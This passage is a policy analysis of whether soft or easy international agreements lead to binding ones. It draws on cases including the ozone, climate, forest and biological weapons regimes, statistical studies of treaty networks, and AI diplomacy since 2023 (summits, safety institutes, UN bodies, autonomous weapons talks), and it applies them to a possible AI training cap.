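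The convention came first because negotiators couldn't finish the CFC protocol they had been working on at the same time, not because they had chosen to start with the easy part. The United States and its partners wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, as the United States largely had at home, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The conference adopted the convention without a protocol and passed a resolution asking UNEP to restart the protocol talks and authorising it to call a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". The resolution also asked interested parties to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls.

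Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries got ten more years. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. In 1992 they brought that deadline forward to 1996. Levels of ozone-destroying chemicals in the air peaked between 1992 and 1994, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2009).

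Two later events also help explain this speed. Two months after the convention's adoption, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international limits. But the resolution gave negotiators a target date, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later credited the workshops with easing the deadlock. The first step therefore probably helped by keeping work going on a limit that governments were already negotiating, rather than by settling the easy questions in the hope that interest in a limit would follow.

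### Climate

Climate negotiators copied the ozone design. The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change required countries to report their emissions and set industrial countries a non-binding aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995 the parties decided that this aim was inadequate and opened talks on binding targets. In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012.

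The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never joined. Canada joined but announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country but lets each choose its own target. Governments must submit targets and report on progress, but they are not legally required to meet the targets. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

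The first step in the climate talks did some harm. The 1992 convention listed the industrial countries expected to act first. The 1995 decision ruled out new commitments for everyone else, and Kyoto's targets followed the same division. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound the United States without also setting targets for developing countries. About nine years later China, which still had no binding target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter. Governments had drawn up the list when little depended on it, and it took them until 2015 to reach an agreement that did not rely on it. An early AI agreement that classified states as "leading developers" could create a similar problem if the leaders changed.

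But the high cost of cutting emissions would have made the Senate reluctant in any case. The convention also provided the reporting system that both Kyoto and Paris relied on. It did lead to some binding cuts, so it was more a flawed first step than a substitute for them.

In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 convention, so even that undemanding first step may not last.

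### Forests

With forests, governments tried the hard agreement first. In 1990 the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies called for a forest convention. Malaysia, India and others saw it as an attempt to control their natural resources, and the 1992 Rio summit produced only a non-binding statement of principles. Two temporary UN panels then spent five years on the subject. In 2000 governments created the UN Forum on Forests and asked it to consider, within five years, whether to recommend a legal framework. It never recommended one. In 2007 it adopted a voluntary instrument instead, which governments have since extended to 2030.

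Dimitrov drew his idea of the decoy institution from this case. In his account, by the late 1990s Canada and Malaysia now wanted a treaty, while the United States had turned against one and Brazil remained opposed. The opponents accepted a permanent forum but made sure it had no power to make policy or carry it out.

The forum can't explain the failure of 1992, because it didn't exist yet. Nor did it prevent action outside it. Companies and campaigners set up schemes to certify timber, and in 2023 the European Union adopted a law against importing goods grown on recently cleared land, although it has since postponed applying it. The strongest evidence that the forum contributed to the lack of a treaty is that several important states wanted a treaty in 2000 and got the forum instead. But Brazil and the United States would probably have refused the treaty anyway, and without them it would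 have covered much less of the world's forest. Dimitrov suggested that a more basic obstacle was the lack of reliable evidence that losing forests in one country harms others. Governments that expect little benefit from their neighbours' restraint have little reason to accept limits themselves.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. To reduce suspicion, the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and similar matters.

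Many parties never sent their reports. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), an interview study with 53 experts, notes that no more than half of the parties reported in any year until 2021. The number reporting then rose to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties (57%) had reported that year, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat.

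Fewer than a third of the reports for 2023 are public, and no official body analyses them. Delegates told interviewers that compiling a report taught them about their own countries' laboratories, but *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* concludes that the exchange has done little to build confidence in compliance. The Soviet Union submitted reports while continuing its weapons programme, so reporting revealed little about who was cheating, as the learning models would predict.

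But the exchange didn't stop governments from seeking verification. In 1991 the same conference that expanded the reports set up a group of experts to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". A special conference accepted the experts' report in 1994 and created a group to negotiate a binding protocol (Littlewood 1999, *The Emerging Protocol to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*). By July 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a 218-page compromise text. States speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported it as a basis for agreement.

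On 25 July the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no changes could make it work. In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley argued that chemical weapons inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be turned to weapons work. He said the United States alone had thousands of such sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Governments would declare only some of them, and inspectors would visit just a portion of the declared sites.

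If governments declared one site in ten and inspectors visited one in ten of the declared sites each year, a site chosen at random would have a 1% chance of a visit that year. By the rule given earlier for a training cap, the penalty for cheating would have to be at least 100 times the gain, even if every visit exposed every violation. A government that hid its work at an undeclared site would face no routine visits. Mahley also argued that inspections could expose business secrets and research on defences against biological attack.

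The American objection to verification was partly self-serving. Borrie reports in *The Limits of Modest Progress* that American negotiators had helped weaken the inspection rules that Washington then called too weak. But he doesn't put most of the blame on the United States. Russia was ambivalent, and China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan resisted strong checks. Other countries could have continued without the United States, but many didn't want rules that left out its large biotechnology industry. Tucker quotes in *Biological Weapons Breakdown* Littlewood's later judgment that the protocol was "not as close to completion" as some people claimed after its collapse.

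A later easy measure fits the crowding-out argument much better than the 1986 exchange does. On the last day of a conference in December 2001, John Bolton, a senior American official, offered annual meetings on condition that the parties ended the protocol group's mandate. Delegates were furious and suspended the conference for a year. In November 2002 they accepted annual meetings on a few practical subjects. Borrie explains that this in effect ruled out formal discussion of resuming the protocol talks. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, complained that no binding agreement could emerge from the new process. The protocol was already in serious trouble, so the meetings didn't cause its failure, but they helped keep verification off the agenda for two decades.

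In 2022 the parties created a working group that can again discuss verification. After 55 working days of substantive talks, about 93.5% of its draft report had provisional agreement at the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because any government can still reject the whole report. At the August session, some delegations objected to wording they had accepted in informal meetings, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures.

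The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The draft would create bodies for scientific advice and for technical help to poorer countries. Its disputed verification text covers what future discussions should include, so even a deal would not bring inspectors.

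### The ASEAN Regional Forum

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set up its Regional Forum in 1994 to discuss security with outside powers including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The forum's 1995 Concept Paper is an unusually explicit plan to start with the easy issues. The forum would begin with confidence-building measures, go on to preventive diplomacy (preventing disputes or keeping them from becoming armed conflicts) and eventually develop ways to resolve conflicts. It would have no secretariat at first, decide by consensus and move at a pace "comfortable to all participants".

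Resistance to the last stage began before the first stage had started. ASEAN had proposed "conflict-resolution mechanisms", but China and other cautious participants had the wording changed to the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts", which *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015) calls meaningless.

The forum then moved very slowly. Six years into the plan, the ASEAN Regional Forum's *2001 ARF Concept and Principles of Preventive Diplomacy* (2001) still warned that preventive diplomacy was unlikely to work in the later stages of a conflict without a high degree of trust. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *2013 ARF Concept Paper on Moving Towards Preventive Diplomacy* (2013) proposed dividing the second stage into smaller stages. Twenty-four years after the plan, Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Hawaii, credited the forum with helping to build confidence but judged that it had made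 little progress on the second and third stages.

The plan had no test for deciding when the participants trusted each other enough to move on. Under the consensus rule, any of them could block the next stage by saying it was too soon. The early activities didn't test trust either, since even a government that planned to seize a disputed reef could join seminars and disaster-relief exercises.

Some experts think the order was a mistake. A conference report from Pacific Forum (2019) records the argument that placing preventive diplomacy between the other two stages stopped the forum from doing it. The order probably did make proposals easier to refuse, because a government could call one premature without opposing it in principle. But China had objected to outside involvement in its territorial disputes from the beginning, so it might not have joined a forum that started with conflict resolution.

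### Why ozone was different

The most obvious difference between the ozone and climate treaties is cost. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares American government estimates for ozone with an economic model's estimates for climate. Complying with the original Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion, and the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if it acted alone. Kyoto would cost it about $325 billion and bring benefits of $12 billion. The climate figures are old and leave out much of the possible damage, but they help explain how the two treaties looked in Washington. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did, so it didn't face a prisoner's dilemma.

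CFC producers could also make money from a ban. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and those with the strongest research programmes expected to sell the replacements. Oil and coal companies had no similar prospect in 1997. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since, but other companies make most of them. An AI developer under a training cap could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no obvious substitute for the more capable one it had planned.

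Ease of verification does not fully explain which issues reached binding limits. Satellites can detect the clearing of forests, yet governments still have no forest treaty. The Montreal Protocol relied mainly on governments' own reports, although independent air measurements later helped. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted. The research and monitoring that seemed undemanding in 1985 had become useful for enforcing a binding limit.

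For biological weapons, by contrast, poor verification was a serious obstacle, because a small laboratory can hide illegal work and leave nothing to measure from outside. The largest AI training runs currently need big data centres, so verifying them is more like verifying chemical plants than biological laboratories. Verification would become harder if developers could spread a run over many small sites.

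The Montreal Protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later restrict products containing them. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits. Amendments extended the import bans to more chemicals.

Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such penalties can turn a collaboration problem into a coordination problem once nearly all countries have joined. Suppose a country saves 3 units a year by staying out, but loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. It does better to join only if the treaty has more than 30 members. The threat was credible partly because the bans also protected members' companies from competitors in countries without limits.

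The 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol had no such penalties. For AI, the closest equivalent would be refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that don't join a cap. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could, however, offer to relax those controls in return for a cap.

Regular review mattered less than the rules for acting on it. The ozone protocol has required an assessment of its controls at least every four years since 1990, and UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists changes made in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement also have reviews about every five years. But the ozone parties can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds every party without separate ratification.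 The biological weapons talks need consensus, so a single government can block progress at every review. CBW Events (2025) notes that without the consensus rule, the group negotiating a biological weapons protocol could have continued its work after 2001, as several delegates wanted. It would then have had to decide whether a protocol without the United States was worth having.

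## Statistical studies: do agreements between states lead to further and deeper ones?

Ozone talks led to binding limits within three years and forest talks never did, so a handful of treaties can be chosen to support either side. Studies of many agreements reduce the risk of such selective choice, but they must still account for states choosing what they sign.

### High compliance and shallow treaties

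States keep most of their treaties, usually without the threat of sanctions. Scholars known as the managerial school concluded that treaties need help with implementation more than enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer with a story about a school-board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, just as states may choose treaties that are easy to keep.

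A model of tariffs illustrates the same point with numbers. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by returning to them. If next year's payoff counts for 95% of this year's, the threat of two years of high tariffs can sustain a 5% cut. But even the threat of permanent high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperating. Two governments that had kept to a 5% cut for decades would still be unable to sustain a 50% cut.

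Downs and colleagues then list about 70 agreements the United States has signed on arms and related matters since 1945, many of them on procedures, notifications and inspections. Like the 1972 freeze, the SALT II treaty of 1979 let both superpowers build more, in this case allowing the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The INF, CFE and START treaties made large cuts, but it is hard to know how deep these treaties were, because the Soviet Union was changing so fast that nobody can say what it would have done without them.

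Rules that became more demanding tended to gain stronger enforcement. Before the World Trade Organization, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The WTO, which came with deeper commitments, adopted rulings automatically unless every member objected. Limits on oil discharges from tankers followed the same pattern. From 1954 to 1978, ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier to check, because an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge at sea. A rule about chips or data centres might similarly be easier to check than one about training runs.

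Downs and colleagues reviewed prominent cases rather than running a statistical test. They would have liked to measure the correlation between enforcement and depth, but found too few strongly enforced agreements. They also had to estimate what states would have done without each treaty, and some of those estimates are open to question. For example, they call the Montreal Protocol shallow partly because most of the cuts in CFCs came before ratification, but companies may have made some of those cuts because they expected the treaty.

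### The managerial reply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, treat states' tendency to comply with treaties as a working assumption. They don't rely on a high compliance rate, which they say nobody can measure. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a percentage. They defend the assumption by arguing that officials follow rules out of routine, and that recalculating the national interest every day would take a lot of effort. They also argue that governments take great care over treaty texts, which would be pointless if they expected to ignore them.

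They attribute most apparent violations to vague wording, to governments lacking the means to carry out what they promised, or to the time that large social and economic changes take. This doesn't answer the objection about depth, as their own example of whaling shows. Members of the whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

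Chayes and Chayes's better argument for easy-first sequencing is that negotiating makes ministries and outside groups work out what they want, and some change their minds. When governments doubt that others would keep a strict rule, they may settle for a looser one. Critics dismiss this as the lowest common denominator, but Chayes and Chayes reply that it may be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". That fits the ozone negotiations well but not those on forests, and they don't estimate how often loose rules lead to stricter ones.

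The two sides disagree less on this than they appear to. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. They even say that new technology, changing prices, domestic change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They also don't claim that easy agreements hinder hard ones.

### How an easy agreement can predict a hard one without causing it

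Imagine 200 pairs of rival states, with relations warming in 100 and cold in the other 100. Of the warming pairs, 80% sign an easy agreement and 50% later sign a hard one. Of the cold pairs, 20% sign the easy agreement and 10% later sign the hard one. Within each group, pairs that signed the easy agreement are no more likely than the others to sign the hard one.

| | Pairs | Later sign a hard agreement |
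|---|---|---|
| **Warming, signed the easy agreement** | 80 | 40 |
| **Warming, did not sign it** | 20 | 10 |
| **Cold, signed the easy agreement** | 20 | 2 |
| **Cold, did not sign it** | 80 | 8 |

A researcher who can't see which relations are warming finds that 42 of the 100 pairs with an easy agreement went on to a hard one, compared with 18 of the 100 without. The easy agreement seems to more than double the chance of the hard one, although it has no effect.

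The easy agreement could even do harm and still look helpful. Suppose it crowds out a fifth of the hard agreements that its signatories would otherwise have reached. About 34 of the 100 pairs would still go on to a hard agreement, nearly twice as many as among the others.

This selection problem has changed how scholars read real treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these countries already differed from the rest, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. The estimated effect depended on how each study dealt with selection.

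Comparing pairs of states whose relations are equally warm, as the table does, requires a good measure of warmth. Trade and voting at the United Nations are rough substitutes, and neither would have shown in early 1985 that Moscow was about to change its policy on inspection. A better comparison would use pairs that signed an easy agreement for a reason unrelated to their relations, such as an accident of scheduling, but such cases are rare.

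### Do agreements spread?

Kinne (2013), in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, studied 1,709 agreements between pairs of states from the Second World War to 1980. He treated them as a network in which each agreement links two countries for three years after it takes effect, and asked whether existing links make new ones more likely. His model simulates governments choosing partners one at a time and estimates how much weight each influence on their choices must have to best reproduce the links that actually formed.

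The table shows how much more likely a state is to choose one partner over another that is otherwise identical.

| Field | Agreements | If they share one more partner | If the partner has one more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commodity trade** | 413 | +75% | +16% |
| **Military, excluding alliances** | 475 | +76% | +22% |
| **Science** | 486 | +121% | +14% |
| **Fisheries** | 335 | almost +300% | +23% |
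| **All four together** | 1,709 | +73% | +5% |

The effect of shared partners compounds, so two states with five shared partners are about 15 times as likely to sign as two otherwise identical states with none. But the starting probability is low for most pairs.

Kinne gives two reasons for the pattern. First, if state C has signed with state B, C presumably considers B reliable, and state A can learn from that if it knows C's standards. Second, A may lose by staying out. When China, Japan and South Korea redrew their fishing rights around 2000, Japan's new agreement with China kept many Chinese boats out of Japanese waters, so they moved into waters that Korean boats fished. South Korea then pressed for faster talks with China, for reasons that had little to do with trust, and their agreement took effect in 2001.

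Kinne's example involving superpower rivals is cultural exchange. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on it in 1955. The Soviet Union then signed exchange agreements with Belgium, Norway, France and Britain, and in 1958 with the United States. In his account, the first four agreements showed the United States what terms the Soviets would accept and that American allies trusted them to keep those terms. But Nikita Khrushchev was also consolidating his power and opening the country to more foreign contact in those years, which could explain all five agreements.

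Kinne's analysis handles this problem better than a simple count because it controls for distance, trade, alliances, shared membership of international organisations, wealth, military power and democracy. The main results hardly change when he also adds Cold War blocs, past conflicts, long-running rivalries and how similarly states vote at the United Nations. His two network measures alone also predict new agreements well. Given one pair of states that signed an agreement and one that didn't, they rank the pair that signed higher about 90% of the time.

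Prediction doesn't establish causation, though, as the 200 imaginary pairs show. In 1960 the science agreements in Europe clustered within each bloc, but by 1980 many crossed between the blocs. A general thaw in relations would produce many such links at about the same time, and would leave groups of three countries all tied to one another, even if no agreement had influenced any other. Controlling for blocs and votes accounts for only part of such a thaw.

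Kinne tests whether two countries are more likely to sign an agreement with each other when both have agreements with the same third country. He doesn't test whether a science agreement between two countries leads them to a military one, which is the question that matters most for sequencing. His results therefore support Washington and Beijing each making similar AI agreements with the same third countries more than they support the two starting with a glossary between themselves.

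### Defence agreements

*Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network* (Kinne 2018) applies the same idea to security. Defence cooperation agreements cover matters such as joint exercises, training, arms purchases and classified information, but don't oblige either side to defend the other. Nearly a thousand are in force. In data covering every country from 1980 to 2010, two countries are again more likely to sign an agreement if they share partners or if one of them already has many agreements. Kinne concludes that since the Cold War these two influences have driven the spread of defence agreements more than common threats or the wish to modernise armies, though threats and modernisation created the demand.

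Here he also tries to show why agreements spread. If governments learn from each other's agreements, the effect should depend on how much they already know. For instance, two states that have signed one defence agreement should have less to learn from third parties before they sign another. Kinne finds that the effects do vary with the quality of governments' information. This is better evidence of cause than the earlier study offers, because a general improvement in relations would not obviously produce that pattern.

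About half of the countries that signed one of these agreements later signed another. Most of the agreements are frameworks that leave the details to later texts, so they resemble the first step that supporters of easy-first sequencing want. After signing, pairs of states held more joint exercises, traded more arms and had fewer military disputes with each other. Some of this may reflect a general rise in joint exercises and peacekeeping missions after the Cold War, but Kinne reports that the pattern still holds in related work that accounts for states choosing their partners.

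He also says that states need some trust before they sign a defence agreement. That makes these agreements less useful as evidence about rivals who lack that trust. When Australia and Indonesia signed one in 1995, the Australian prime minister, Paul Keating, called it "a declaration of trust". Indonesia cancelled the agreement four years later, during the crisis over East Timor. Russia and Ukraine had also signed defence agreements before Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

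None of these agreements sets a cap on anything. A defence ministry that signs one gains training, equipment or information, whereas a limit on AI development would make it give something up. Kinne's two studies therefore show that agreements multiply, but can't show that they become deeper.

### From easy subjects to security, and from soft law to hard

There is less evidence that cooperation spreads from economic or environmental matters to security. Kinne and Peinhardt, in *Bilateral treaty networks*, study investment treaties and defence agreements together. They argue that earlier work on spillover between the two fields focused too narrowly on pairs of states and neglected their ties with others. If so, a simple comparison of pairs with and without an investment treaty could miss spillover that passes through a third country, or attribute to the treaty the effects of other countries'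 agreements.

Tobias Ide's *Does Environmental Peacemaking Between States Work?* (2018) is closer to the AI case because it looks specifically at rivals. He found that environmental agreements helped rivals reconcile, but only in favourable conditions, such as stable domestic politics, strong interest in environmental problems and a reconciliation that had already begun. By including the last condition, Ide takes the selection problem seriously, since he treats warming relations as part of the explanation. His finding suggests that an agreement may speed up reconciliation but can't be relied on to start it.

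At least one study has directly tested the idea that soft law grows into hard law. *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, by George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom (2000), examined environmental regimes. In the transformational model, governments begin with weak duties and broad membership, and expect learning and habit to deepen the commitments later. The study found little evidence that regimes built this way became deeper than others. However, governments may choose a weak start for the hardest problems, where progress is likely to be slow anyway, so the comparison could make weak starts look less effective than they are.

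Researchers also lack a good list of soft agreements. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, but no such rule covers declarations, codes and joint statements. Those that led to a treaty are easy to find because they appear in the treaty's history, but many of the others are poorly recorded. A sample built from treaty histories would greatly overstate how often soft agreements lead to treaties.

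## Multilateral AI diplomacy since 2023: summits, safety institutes and the United Nations

Governments have made most of their soft agreements on AI recently and in public, so we can count the ones that led nowhere as well as the ones that led further. The first soft agreement in each process could have led to a harder one, led to nothing, or been used as an argument against a harder one. The table shows the results up to late November 2026.

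| Process | First soft step | Harder step | Soft step used against a harder one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summits** | Declaration, 2023 | None between governments; some company promises became domestic law | No clear case |
| **Safety institutes** | Network, 2024 | None | Once, by a company |
| **UN bodies** | General Assembly resolution, 2024 | None | No clear case |
| **Council of Europe** | Feasibility study, 2020 | Treaty with wide exemptions, 2024 | No clear case |
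| **Autonomous weapons** | Guiding principles, 2019 | Mandate to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding, 2026 | Yes, by the United States |

### Four summits

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on AI, but the signatories agreed to keep meeting. The summit also commissioned a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to write a scientific report on the risks.

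The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. On paper, this came close to a limit on development, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could penalise a company for ignoring them. Separately, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds before the following summit.

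Governments had not agreed on shared thresholds by the time they met in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that barely covered dangerous capabilities. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the meeting against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement didn't deal adequately with national security or give enough practical detail on global governance.

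The United States, Britain and China signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. It dealt mainly with economic benefits, wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation. The hosts won back the missing signatures by asking signatories to commit to very little. Commitments on dangerous capabilities therefore became firmer for about six months after Bletchley, then weakened over the next 21 months.

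The change of US government in January 2025 explains much of that reversal, much as Gorbachev's arrival explains the opposite change at Stockholm. The summit format also made the reversal easy, because each host chose its own subject and there was no secretariat to return unfinished work on thresholds to the agenda.

Some of what the companies promised in Seoul became binding under domestic law. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law was probably easier to pass because several companies had already published frameworks. But it left out the companies' promise to stop, which was the part most like a cap.

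### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. In November 2024, institutes and government offices formed a network with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They jointly tested, among other things, how well safeguards work in different languages and, later, how AI agents handle sensitive information. The institutes learned from these tests that small differences in method can change a result, which is useful to anyone who wants a common standard.

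The most sensitive work stayed within a smaller group. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, checking among other things whether they could help with biological and cyber attacks. Keeping such tests among allies fits Bucknall and colleagues' warning about what a testing partner could learn, but it also means the network has built most of its capacity where it is least useful for verifying a cap on a rival.

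Both founding institutes then changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped work on bias to concentrate on crime, weapons and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, with instructions to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and to examine rivals' models for security flaws. Within months it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The network removed "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

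The British change arguably brought the institute's work closer to the dangers a cap would address. The American change is more worrying for easy-first sequencing because it shows that a government can keep testing capacity built for cooperation and use it for competition instead.

China does not belong to the network. Several Chinese research bodies formed an association in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the institutes, and that July the Chinese government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. If the two sets of institutions develop separate methods, Washington and Beijing could face the same choice as the two states deciding between standards X and Y, but with more already invested in each standard.

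OpenAI made the clearest attempt to use this voluntary cooperation against a binding rule. In August 2025, while California was considering its law, the company asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's voluntary code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with the American institute. California passed its law the next month anyway.

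### The UN panel and the European treaty

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither may deal with military AI or make rules. By February 2026 the United States had changed its position. That month the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

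The panel resembles the first step in the ozone talks, but the ozone negotiators also had an unfinished protocol and a target date. Governments have given the UN's AI bodies neither, so those bodies could meet for years without missing any set goal.

In 2020, a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, examined whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee then negotiated the Framework Convention on AI, which commits its parties to making sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU, Israel and the United States were among the first to sign.

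An earlier agreement on terminology helped. Negotiators based the treaty's definition of an AI system on one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had revised in November 2023, so shared vocabulary did carry over into binding law. But the governments involved mostly trusted each other, and the definition didn't determine who would have to give something up.

The treaty is binding but has little depth. It sets no limit on AI development, largely because of its exemptions. It leaves out national defence entirely and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments may also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take other measures. A developer could therefore train a much more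 capable model without falling under the treaty's main duties.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other AI issue. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the talks began with a 2013 mandate for informal meetings of experts, which were held in each of the next three years.

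In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. The first, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, imposed no new obligations. But governments disagreed about what should come next. In its commentary on the principles, the U.S. Department of Defense (2020) called the first one foundational and wanted the experts to clarify what existing law requires, while other governments wanted new law. Governments had agreed on the principles but not on what the principles were for, which is the problem Hoffmann saw in European integration.

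The disagreement became public in December 2021, when Josh Dorosin, a US official, rejected a "legally-binding instrument" and told the meeting that the best way forward was "a non-binding code of conduct", NDTV reported. The five-yearly review conference later that month agreed on neither. A US proposal to spend two years on the code got little support, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), which also argued that voluntary measures would make it easier for the weapons to come into wide use. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that Russia also favoured a code over a treaty.

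In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, with ten voluntary measures. Later that month 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, meeting in Costa Rica, called for a binding treaty (Breaking Defense, 2023). The evidence that the declaration was a substitute for a treaty is weaker than for the 2021 code, which Dorosin had explicitly offered in place of one. The timing suggests a substitute, but the declaration covers military AI in general, and in a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general the United States called it "complementary to but independent from" the Geneva talks.

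The same submission shows how a government can use a weak body to keep control of an issue. The United States described the Geneva expert group as "uniquely suitable" and warned that efforts elsewhere could cause fragmentation if they left out interested states or did not work by consensus. Since consensus gives Washington a veto, this amounted to asking treaty supporters to stay in a forum where it could block them. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the rule to block negotiations. The group made these states' existing opposition more effective.

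### A definition that took eleven years

Even terminology, supposedly the easiest subject, was hard to agree on. The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It says this definition covers the Phalanx and Aegis systems, which have defended ships for decades. A broad definition is harmless in a code of conduct, but a ban that used one could outlaw weapons that navies already use.

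The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has its origins in expert meetings that began in 2014. The United States had thought the group could do without a working definition, but by 2024 it accepted that the lack of agreement on what the weapons were had led governments to want different outcomes. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft as of December 2025, provisionally describes these systems as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The experts also recorded that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so any government could still reopen the description. This is what Fearon's argument predicts for definitions on which a limit may depend.

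### The review conference of November 2026

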